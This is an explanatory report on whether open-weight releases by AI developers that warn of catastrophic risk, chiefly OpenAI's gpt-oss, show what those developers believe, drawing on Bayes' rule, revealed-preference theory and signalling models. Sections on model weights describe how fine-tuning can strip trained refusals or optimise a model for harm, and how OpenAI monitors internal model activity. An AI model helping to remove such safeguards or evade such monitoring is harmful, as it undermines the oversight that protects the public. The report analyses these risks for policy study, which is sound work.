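# Open-weight releases by AI developers that publicly warn of catastrophic risk

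## What publishing model weights means, and why it raises a question about belief

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Google and OpenAI have all published such models. They also run closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Leaders of some AI companies have signed written warnings that the technology could cause a catastrophe comparable to nuclear war. The releases seem at odds with these warnings, because a developer cannot take published weights back. Whether the releases are evidence of what these developers believe depends on what weights are, what a stranger can do with them, and how much the people who gave the warnings actually claimed.

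### What a downloaded model allows

A language model works by doing arithmetic. It takes in text, calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights are the numbers used in the calculation. Before training they are random, and the model produces gibberish. Training runs the model over enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. The finished model's abilities, whether in French grammar or organic chemistry, come from the final values of those weights. Developers don't write the chemistry in as rules, so they can't remove it by deleting a line of code.

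Finding a model's weights takes a great deal of computing, while copying them takes almost none. The larger of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI published in August 2025, took 2.1 million hours of computing on NVIDIA's H100 chips to train, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A single chip would have needed about 240 years. The resulting file holds 116.8 billion parameters in roughly 61 gibibytes and fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

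Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without an account or an internet connection. They can ask it anything, as often as their hardware allows, without anyone else seeing the questions, and they can write their own system prompt. They can also inspect the intermediate values the model computes, which researchers like because closed services usually hide them.

People who download the weights can also train the model further. This is called fine-tuning, and it usually uses a much smaller and more specialised set of examples to change how the model behaves or make it better at chosen tasks. Because it starts from weights that already work, it can cost a tiny fraction of the original training run. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes written in its own style, and someone who wants help with a crime can use the same procedure.

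This matters for safety because refusals are also a product of training. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to decline a wide range of harmful requests, but that tendency is stored in the weights like everything else the model learned, so more training can change it. OpenAI warned in the model card that attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals or optimise them directly for harm. Getting past refusals exposes only what the model could already do, while optimising for harm adds skill, which takes suitable data and some expertise. OpenAI also filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data to leave less for an attacker to expose, though an attacker with the right documents can try to put the knowledge back.

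### Open source, closed services and the point of no return

People often call such models "open source". Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, does so in *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025), though OpenAI itself calls them "open-weight". Open-source software comes with the human-readable code from which anyone can rebuild the program. The nearest equivalent for a language model would include the training data and the training code. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use, along with code for running them. It described the training data in only a sentence or two, as trillions of fragments of text with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. The difference between open weights and open source is large for a scientist who wants to reproduce the model, but it hardly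 matters to someone who wants to misuse it, because the weights are the part they need.

With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's computers. Customers send text and get text back, and the developer can read the traffic, block a request, close an account, quickly correct a fault or retire the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows how much control this allows by describing how the company monitors its own research. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of surfacing a concern. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the running of a trained model) that it monitors. After a security incident that summer involving Hugging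 Face, the company also halted whole classes of work on its research machines and let them resume one at a time. This work was internal, but OpenAI could monitor and stop it because it held the weights, which is also why it can monitor and stop customers' use.

Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used, because it runs on other people's machines. The developer can release a safer version later, but nobody has to switch, and people with the worst intentions have the least reason to. Nor can it withdraw the model, since deleting the official download page leaves existing copies in place. OpenAI conceded in the gpt-oss model card that after release it would have no way to add further protections or revoke access. Businesses building on gpt-oss would sometimes have to add their own versions of the safeguards built into OpenAI's hosted products.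 A conscientious business may do so, but an attacker won't. A licence or usage policy still applies, but it restrains only people who intend to obey it or whom someone can find and sue.

Because publishing weights is irreversible, a developer's decision covers every later year but rests on the evidence available at release. Cheaper fine-tuning, better software for connecting models to tools, or new techniques could make the same model more useful to an attacker than it was when the developer tested it. The risk can also fall as defences improve and newer models surpass the old one. Irreversibility is a reason for care before publishing, but it doesn't make a model dangerous, and a weak model can remain harmless however long it stays public.

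### Who has warned, and of what

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that has become the standard reference point for warnings of this kind. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

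Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Other signatories from OpenAI included its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, its then chief technology officer Mira Murati, and co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei and Microsoft chief technology officer Kevin Scott also signed. So did Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, a company best known for publishing the weights of its image generator. OpenAI is therefore not the only developer to have combined such warnings with open releases, and the combination dates back to at least 2023.

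*Statement on AI Extinction*, a launch-day post, listed executives from Microsoft and Google among the signers, "but notably not Meta". CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face either. Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, whom the Center lists as co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both signed. Musk is not among the fifty or so names that the Center displays most prominently, but there are more than 350 signers, so his absence from that group proves little about his views.

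In this report, a developer "publicly warns of catastrophic risk" if its chief executive, or someone of similar standing, has publicly endorsed the claim that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or comparable lasting harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind meet that test on the 2023 statement alone, but Meta does not.

The signers committed themselves to less than the word "extinction" might suggest. The sentence gives no probability or date, so a person who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign it in good conscience, and so could a person who put it at one in two. It also doesn't specify which systems pose the danger or mention publishing weights. OpenAI's more recent warnings are similar. Its post *People must remain in control of the future* warned that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Altman and the company's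 president, Greg Brockman, wrote the post together in November 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Their warning was about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, rather than a model that runs on a laptop.

### High and Critical capability

A developer that warns about only some models needs a way to tell which ones. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy that sorts models by dangerous capability and sets the safeguards each level requires. The company tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. In each, it is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

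In OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology and chemistry, the test is whether the model could give meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and so enable them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI counts the help as meaningful only if it goes beyond what the novice could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, the arrival of other capable models since 2021 does not lower a new model's score. The framework therefore separates how dangerous a model is from its marginal risk, which is the danger that its release adds to what people can already do.

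The next level up, Critical, means a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. In biology, a model would reach this level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the entire engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

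OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risk. For a model at the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions.

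Many safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring traffic and closing accounts, work only while the developer controls access to the weights. The case that an open release is safe therefore depends almost entirely on one finding, that the model stays below the High threshold even after someone has tampered with it.

This report quotes the second version of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, which appears still to be in force in late 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI announced in its August post on pacing that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it placed a model at Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*). OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

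"Severe harm" in this framework means something much smaller than extinction. The earlier version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, also set a lower bar for "catastrophic risk", which it defined as any risk of severe harm to many individuals, including threats to human existence, or of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model rated High could help kill thousands of people and still be nowhere near capable of causing human extinction. OpenAI's finding that a model is below High is therefore evidence about that model, but very little evidence about whether the company's leaders still fear the danger described in the statement they signed in 2023.

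### The puzzle, and three ways to read it

When a developer whose leaders warn that AI could end in catastrophe publishes a model's weights, anyone can take the model, and the developer permanently gives up every means of monitoring or stopping what people do with it. A suspicious observer would conclude that either the warning or the release must be insincere or reckless, because people who truly feared the technology would not release it. That suspicion is a reasonable starting point, but it treats at least three different states of mind as one.

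The release may show that a developer's leaders don't believe the warning they signed. They might have signed because their peers were signing, to look responsible, or to influence the regulation that would follow.

A developer's leaders may believe their warning but think it doesn't apply to the model they are releasing. If they think the danger lies in systems well beyond today's, they could publish a weaker model without contradicting themselves, provided they had good grounds for calling it weak. If so, what matters most is how they tested it.

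Alternatively, an AI developer may believe the warning, accept that it applies to some degree to the model it is releasing, and publish the weights because other aims matter more to it. Those aims could be commercial, such as winning over software developers or keeping up with a rival that publishes its own weights. They could also be public-spirited, such as giving poorer users access or letting outside researchers study the model. On this reading, the warning is sincere, and what is open to dispute is the developer's priorities.

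These readings can all be true within one company. Individuals sign warnings, but a release is the organisation's decision, and "what OpenAI believes" is shorthand for the views of whoever had the power to make it. Under the Preparedness Framework, a safety adviser who thinks a model is too dangerous to publish can recommend against releasing it, and an executive who disagrees can overrule them.

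## How a release can count as evidence of what a developer believes

If a chief executive signs a statement that AI could cause human extinction, and two years later the company publishes a model's weights, someone who had assumed the executive meant it will probably become less sure. How much less depends on how likely the release would be if the executive believed the warning, and how likely if not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these two likelihoods. For AI developers both are guesses, so the result is only as reliable as those guesses. The calculation is still useful because it shows that someone accusing a developer of insincerity needs more evidence than the release itself.

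### The inference in odds form

Call the release R, and let W be the hypothesis that the people who decided on it believe the warning. P(W) is the probability of W before the observer hears about the release. P(W | R) is the probability of W given the release, and P(R | W) is the probability that people who believed the warning would make such a release. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

P(W | R) / P(not W | R) = [P(W) / P(not W)] × [P(R | W) / P(R | not W)]

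In words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

The prior odds compare the probability that the developer believes its warning with the probability that it doesn't, before considering the release. An observer who thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the warning is sincere has prior odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 7 to 3. The observer should base this estimate on everything except the release, such as what the executives said before they had a company to promote, or what they have told colleagues in private.

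The likelihood ratio is the probability of the release if the decision-makers believe the warning, divided by its probability if they don't. A ratio of 1 means the release is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means it is evidence that they don't believe the warning. The posterior odds are the observer's odds after taking the release into account. A probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus one, so odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3/4.

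The likelihood ratio compares how often developers who fear AI publish their models' weights with how often developers who don't fear it do so. Those who fear AI may well be unlikely to publish, but the others may be unlikely to as well, since most companies would rather sell access to a product than give it away. If the first group published one time in ten and the second one time in nine, a release would be almost no evidence of what the developer believes.

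"Not W" covers everyone else, including executives who signed without giving the warning much thought.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer starts with a 0.7 probability that a developer's warning is sincere, then learns that the developer has published a model's weights. On a naive reading, a developer that believed the warning would publish the weights with probability 0.1, and one that didn't would publish them with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 1/6, so the posterior odds are 7 to 18, and the probability that the warning is sincere drops to 0.28.

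Now suppose the observer also knows that the model had passed a test for dangerous capabilities, which the law required or an outside body carried out. The pass removes much of a believer's reason to hold the model back, so the probability that a believer publishes rises to 0.5. An unbeliever had less reason to hold back, so that probability rises only to 0.7. With the same prior, the probability that the developer is sincere is now 0.625, so the release still counts slightly against sincerity.

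If the developer chose to run the test itself, that choice is also evidence. Suppose sincere developers run such tests with probability 0.8 and insincere ones with probability 0.4. The observer then multiplies the odds that the developer is sincere by a further factor of 2. This brings the probability of sincerity to about 0.77, which is higher than before the release, so testing and publishing together have made the warning more credible. But an insincere developer may test just as often, because customers, journalists and governments expect it. In that case the extra factor is 1, and the probability is only 0.625.

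| What the observer learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the warning is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 0.70 |
| The developer published the weights | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.28 |
| It published them after the model passed a test that someone else required or ran | 0.5 / 0.7 | 0.625 |
| It chose to test, and sincere developers test more often | (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.7) | about 0.77 |
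| It chose to test, and both kinds test equally often | (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.7) | 0.625 |

The last two rows assume that a model is equally likely to pass no matter who designs the test. That assumption could easily be wrong, because a developer that only wants a passing result can design an easy test. If insincere developers' models passed nine times in ten and sincere developers' models six times in ten, the 0.77 would fall to about 0.69. With those same pass rates, if both kinds of developer also tested equally often, the 0.625 would fall to about 0.53. The quality of a test therefore affects how well a release indicates what the developer believes, as well as whether the model is safe.

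The conclusion also depends heavily on the observer's prior. On the naive reading, an observer who began with a 0.9 probability that the developer is sincere would end at 0.6, while one who began at 0.3 would end at about 0.07. The two could agree on every detail of the release and still disagree about the developer's sincerity because they started with different priors.

### Which belief, and whose

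So far the example has grouped people who fear today's models with people who fear only far more capable systems. To see how much this matters, suppose the observer splits the 0.7 evenly between the two groups. That gives a 0.35 chance that the decision-makers fear models like this one, a 0.35 chance that they fear only much more capable systems, and still a 0.3 chance that they don't believe the warning at all. Suppose also that people who fear this kind of model would publish it with probability 0.1, and everyone else with probability 0.6.

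After the release, the probability that the developer fears models like this one falls from 0.35 to about 0.08. The probability that it fears only later systems rises to 0.49, and the probability that it doesn't believe the warning rises to 0.42. The odds between these last two possibilities stay at 7 to 6. On these numbers, the release is good evidence that the developer thought this model was safe enough, but no evidence about whether the developer fears superintelligence.

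A critic could fairly object that people who fear later systems should be warier of publishing than people who fear nothing. An open release may help rivals catch up, or create an expectation that the next, more capable model will also be open. If that worry cut their probability of publishing from 0.6 to 0.4, the odds of 7 to 6 in favour of fearing later systems would become 9 to 7 in favour of not believing. The release would then be evidence about the larger belief, though much weaker evidence than on the naive reading.

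A release is also weaker evidence of a person's beliefs when that person had less control over the decision. Suppose the chief executive's view decides half of all cases, and in the other half colleagues publish with probability 0.6 whatever the executive thinks. The probability of a release from a company with a sincere chief executive is then 0.35, instead of 0.1 when the executive decides every case. An observer who starts with a 0.7 probability that the executive is sincere ends at about 0.58 instead of 0.28. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who signed the 2023 statement while they were at OpenAI, had both left by the time it published gpt-oss, so the release is no evidence of what either of them believes.

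People also change their minds, so a release is evidence only of what they thought when they approved it. An executive who feared extinction in 2023 but had stopped worrying by 2025 might publish a model without having lied on either occasion.

### Why a choice doesn't reveal a belief by itself

A woman drives over a mountain pass in a snowstorm. She may think the road is safe, or she may think it's dangerous but have a child in the back seat who needs a hospital. Someone watching from the roadside can't tell which from seeing her drive past.

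In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey interpreted a person's degrees of belief as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the values a person places on each possible outcome, each multiplied by the probability they give it. Because belief and value are multiplied, different pairs can give the same result. A one in a thousand chance of a loss rated at 1,000 counts as much as a one in ten chance of a loss rated at 10. A developer that publishes weights may therefore think harm very unlikely, or think it fairly likely but care a great deal about the benefits. Defenders of open releases have tried to turn this trade-off into a rule.

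Seeing more choices helps if either the belief or the motive stays the same. If the woman stays at home on the next stormy night, when her child is well, the watcher learns that she did think the road was dangerous. Similarly, a developer that publishes its weaker models and keeps its strongest ones closed seems to be withholding the models it considers dangerous. But a company that cared only about revenue would withhold much the same models, because the strongest ones also earn the most money when customers have to pay for access.

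Economists have long tried to make a similar inference, from what people choose to what they want. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the attempt to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of things nobody can observe, such as utility. Later economists worked out how to build a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that this approach, called *revealed preference*, treats choice as the basic fact and a preference as merely a formal description of choices, with no reference to motive.

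The standard objection is that a choice shows what someone wants only if the observer already knows what that person believes. Beck illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. An economist who concluded that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi would make bad predictions about her next meal. Models of consumer choice usually avoid the problem by assuming that shoppers know everything relevant about their purchases. That assumption may be tolerable when someone buys bread, but a developer publishing a new model can't know everything that strangers will manage to do with it. It could publish a dangerous model while sincerely believing it was harmless.

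With AI developers, the inference goes the other way, from choices to beliefs, but the same obstacle applies. An observer would first have to know how much the developer values market share, scientific openness, or access for people who can't pay.

Behaviour can also be strategic. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised the theory of revealed preference, notably in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, he argued that talk of "revealing" a preference presupposes an inner state to reveal. It then takes evidence to tell whether someone's conduct expresses that state or serves a covert end. This applies to releases as much as to warnings, since an executive might approve an open release just to look generous.

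Some economists would reply that there is no hidden fact to find, because beliefs and preferences are only ways of describing patterns in what people do. Philosophers call this view behaviourism. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that mental states are as real as electrons and that scientists may infer both from their effects. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, goes further and recommends abandoning the notion of revealed preference because it is unclear.

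The dispute affects what counts as evidence. If beliefs are real states with many effects, then what people say about them, in public or in private, is evidence alongside what they do. Beck mentions verbal reports, psychology and neuroscience as possible sources of evidence about preferences and beliefs. A signed warning can therefore still be evidence of what the signer believes, even after the signer's company does something that seems to conflict with it. An observer has to weigh each piece of evidence, partly by how hard it would have been to fake.

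### What it costs to fake a signal

In the classic treatment of this problem, *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence imagined an employer who can't tell productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. In his numerical example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value and the other produces 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the others y/2, counting money, time and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else.

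If the threshold is 1.5, a less productive worker who studied would earn 2 and pay 1.5, leaving 0.5, so they are better off skipping education and taking the wage of 1. A more productive worker pays only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so they are better off studying. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer is right to pay them more. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result.

Now suppose education costs everyone y. Nobody studies if the threshold is 1.5, and everybody does if it is 0.8. Either way, the employer can't tell the workers apart. Spence concluded that, in general, a signal distinguishes people only if it costs the better ones less. A signal that costs everybody the same fails this test, even if the cost is very high.

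By this standard, signing the 2023 extinction statement was weak evidence of belief, because it took believers and unbelievers about the same effort. Unbelievers may have felt some discomfort at lying, which Spence would have counted as part of the effort, but that difference is small.

Danger tests are more promising because a developer's beliefs affect how much it loses if a test finds its model dangerous. A developer that fears catastrophe would want to know about the danger and would hold the model back anyway, while one that doesn't would lose a release it saw nothing wrong with. The expense of testing doesn't distinguish the two. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse before publishing it, the staff time and computing would have cost the same whatever its leaders believed. Testing is hard to fake as a sign of belief when a bad result has consequences, for instance because the developer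 promised in advance to publish whatever it found, or because outsiders ran the test. If the developer can quietly bury a bad result, both kinds have little to lose by testing, and the observer's estimate returns to 0.625.

Precautions that require a sacrifice raise the same difficulty. OpenAI gave up valuable research time when it halted some kinds of work after the Hugging Face incident. Fear of catastrophe would explain that decision, but so would fear of lawsuits, regulators or bad press.

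Reputation can sometimes replace signalling costs in making a signal credible. Spence limited his model to people who, like most job seekers, enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. AI developers release new models repeatedly, so a developer caught exaggerating the safety of one would have trouble persuading anyone that the next is safe.

A release works as a signal only if the audience eventually finds out the truth, as an employer does some time after hiring. Outsiders can check a developer's claim that an open model gives little help with making a pathogen, because they can download the model and try. *Signaling to Experts* extends Spence's model to buyers who, like these outsiders, can partly judge quality for themselves, some better than others. But no one can test a warning about superintelligence on a system that doesn't exist yet, and if the worst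 version came true, there might be nobody left to credit the developer with honesty.

### The charge in print

David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI czar, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using government rules to shut out competitors. According to Kahn's summary in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026), Sacks claims that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict regulation that only it could easily comply with, eliminating competition from start-ups and open-source models. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense".

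Sacks was attacking a company that keeps its models closed, so his charge isn't based on any release of weights. Nor does it show that the company disbelieves its own warnings, since a company can think a technology dangerous and still profit from rules against it. In the same exchange, Sacks wrote that "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", and contrasted this with his own view that it is too powerful to centralise. Read literally, this means Sacks accepts that Amodei believes what he says but disagrees about what should follow from it.

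Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the regulations it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. He also said he favoured rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks. In his view, open models only partly solve the problem of concentrated power, because training and running them still takes a lot of computing power.

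If Amodei's description is accurate, it is the right kind of evidence, since a company trying to crush small rivals would be less likely to exempt them. But it is limited evidence, because Anthropic's most serious competitors are other very large companies, and exempting start-ups does little to weaken its position against them. Kahn also thinks Sacks exaggerates how far regulation destroys competition, and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules. That weakens the prediction that regulation would leave Anthropic without rivals, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic hopes regulation will do.

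Baker also blamed Amodei for feeding the public's hostility to AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres and, he fears, is making business harder for AI companies. If he is right, a purely self-interested executive has some reason not to issue warnings, which complicates Baker's charge of capture. The two complaints are compatible, because a warning could hurt the whole industry while hurting Anthropic's rivals more. But someone who makes both has to explain why that advantage would be worth the harm to Anthropic's own business.

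There is some evidence that warning of risk can hurt a developer. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) carried a Financial Times analysis of statements, posts and articles by Anthropic and Amodei. In 2026, five of every thousand words they used concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Sam Altman. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and some technologists blamed the company's repeated warnings.

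A ban on foreign customers is a real loss for Anthropic, even if it is temporary, as Kahn describes it, but it is only limited evidence that the company is sincere. A loss shows sincerity only if the speaker expected it and spoke anyway. It is also unclear whether this loss would hurt a sincere company less than an insincere one, as Spence's condition requires. Amodei denied that warnings by AI leaders were the main cause of public hostility and blamed a broader crisis of trust. If he is right, his warnings harm the industry less than Baker supposes, so making them is weaker evidence that he believes them.

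The argument from open releases is different, because an observer who thinks publishing weights makes a developer's warning less credible must also think that declining to publish them makes it more credible. With the naive numbers from the worked example, a release lowers the probability that the developer is sincere from 0.7 to 0.28, and a decision not to release raises it to 0.84. The chance of a release on those numbers is one in four, so the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.7 again. If the average were different, the observer could know in advance which way the evidence would move their estimate on average.

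A critic can't treat an open release as proof that a developer doesn't believe its warnings and also treat closed weights alone as proof of the same thing. A critic who doubts that a developer with closed weights believes its warnings needs other evidence, such as the developer's lobbying. That evidence has to outweigh whatever reason the closed weights give to think the developer is sincere.

Critics who accuse developers of insincerity also tend to overlook a more ordinary failing, which is that people come to believe what suits them. Executives whose rival has just published a popular model may honestly conclude from an ambiguous test result that their own model is safe enough, and they may still be frightened of AI in general. Outsiders can't use a release to distinguish them from executives who weighed the same result fairly, because both groups publish and give the same reasons.

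When a model does badly on a test, people who reason fairly keep to the standard they set beforehand, while people who want a particular answer decide that the standard was too strict, repeat the test until the model passes, or scrutinise bad results much harder than good ones. A precise threshold makes this harder to do, and OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021 is more precise than a promise to release models "responsibly". A developer's delayed and cancelled releases are therefore better evidence of how it reasons than its completed ones, but outsiders rarely hear about a model that a company decided to drop.

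## What OpenAI has said about catastrophe and about open models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. In the same post, *Better language models and their implications*, the company declined to publish the full model, saying it was worried that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and produce abusive posts, spam and phishing emails. Four years later, Sam Altman and others ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which are much greater harms than those OpenAI described in 2019.

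### From GPT-2 to closed models

OpenAI first published a version of GPT-2 about a twelfth of the full size, then larger ones in May and August 2019. Meanwhile, outside researchers looked for misuse. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist positions, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each. OpenAI reported this result in November 2019 but published the full weights anyway, saying it had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. Survey respondents had also rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next-largest model's, at 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. OpenAI added that motivated people could build such models without its help.

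In 2025, OpenAI held gpt-oss back, tested what fine-tuning could make it do, and then released it. It had followed much the same sequence with GPT-2 in 2019, before it had any product to sell. The 2019 caution is therefore somewhat better evidence of real concern than later caution that also protected revenue, although withholding a model also attracts attention. It is less clear whose concern it was, because Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who wrote the original GPT-2 post with Ilya Sutskever and others, soon left to found Anthropic.

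GPT-3 followed in 2020, and OpenAI kept its weights private. Customers used the model through an API, which let their software send it text and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, most small organisations couldn't have afforded to run such a large model, and the company could cut off people who misused it. The first reason would apply even to a developer with no fear of AI. The third applies as much to spam and harassment, the kinds of misuse OpenAI named, as to catastrophe. In the following years, the company published the weights of Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text, but it kept its flagship language models closed.

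### The warnings of 2023

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. In a January 2023 interview he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that May he signed the extinction statement.

In March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4 without disclosing even the model's size, citing both competition and safety. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, quotes what Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge about the company's earlier openness: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can, would be so potent that open-sourcing it made no sense, and he expected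 this to be obvious to everyone within a few years. But he also said that competition was still a more important reason for secrecy than safety.

Sutskever explained the position more fully at Stanford University a month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He said that open models keep power from collecting in the hands of a few companies, and that publishing them is "a great thing" at low levels of capability but becomes "obviously irresponsible" at some higher level. His example was an AI that someone could tell to set up a biological research laboratory, and that would then do the paperwork, rent the space, hire the technicians and collect the results. The interviewer asked whether this reasoning or the need for money had led OpenAI to close its models. Sutskever answered that current models weren't capable enough for safety to be the reason.

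Sutskever could easily have claimed the nobler motive but didn't, so his account is more credible than most executives' statements about their own companies. It also means that OpenAI's decision to keep its models closed in that period is poor evidence that the company feared them, since its chief scientist had said it did so mainly for another reason.

### What OpenAI told the US government in 2024

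In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, was collecting views on powerful models with widely available weights. OpenAI (2024) replied that there was not yet sufficient evidence about catastrophic risks from more advanced systems, and that "we can't rule them out, nor be certain they're imminent". This is a weaker warning than the sentence Altman had signed ten months earlier, but it doesn't contradict that sentence, which gave no probability.

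OpenAI argued that the best American AI industry would include both open and closed models. It also said that if it published its best models, it would lose the ability to see how people used them. It and Microsoft had recently caught hackers working for foreign states who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and had disrupted their operations. OpenAI would never have seen the hackers if they had been running the models on their own hardware.

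The company then said that before publishing a model's weights, a developer should test the model with the modifications that attackers could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. If an open model still proved severely dangerous, the company said, the only way to make its release safer might be to strengthen society's defenses, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

OpenAI proposed this standard well over a year before it published gpt-oss, and about ten months before a Chinese competitor gave it a pressing commercial reason to publish an open model. The timing makes it hard to argue that OpenAI invented the idea of testing a fine-tuned model as an excuse for a release it had already decided on. It could still have chosen the details of the test with that release in mind.

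OpenAI also wrote that only models costing on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars should need an assessment for catastrophic risk. The final training run of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $6 million at an assumed $3 an hour, excluding research. OpenAI later tested the model even though, at that cost, its own proposal might have exempted it. The testing is modest evidence of concern, because OpenAI justified the exemption as a way to avoid burdening developers with small budgets, and it isn't one of them.

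The comment is better evidence on the charge of regulatory capture, which David Sacks has made against Anthropic and critics could as easily make against OpenAI. A company that wanted to use fear to suppress open competitors had an ideal opportunity when a government agency asked about them. OpenAI did not ask for a ban on open weights, and it wanted small developers left alone. It supported assessments that would have applied to the most expensive models, open or closed, including its own.

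### DeepSeek and the change of course

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1, an open model that reasoned well and had reportedly cost little to build. On 31 January Altman answered questions from the public on Reddit. Asked about releasing model weights, he said OpenAI was discussing it (Willison, 2025). He said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but not everyone there agreed, and it wasn't the highest priority. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), he also called R1 "a very good model" and predicted that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years.

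Within two years, two of OpenAI's founders had said that the company had been wrong about openness, but they meant opposite things. They may have disagreed less than it sounds, because Sutskever objected to publishing extremely powerful models, and Altman didn't say that he would publish those. Altman's reply also doesn't show that he had become less afraid of AI, since he didn't say so and may have changed his mind only about strategy.

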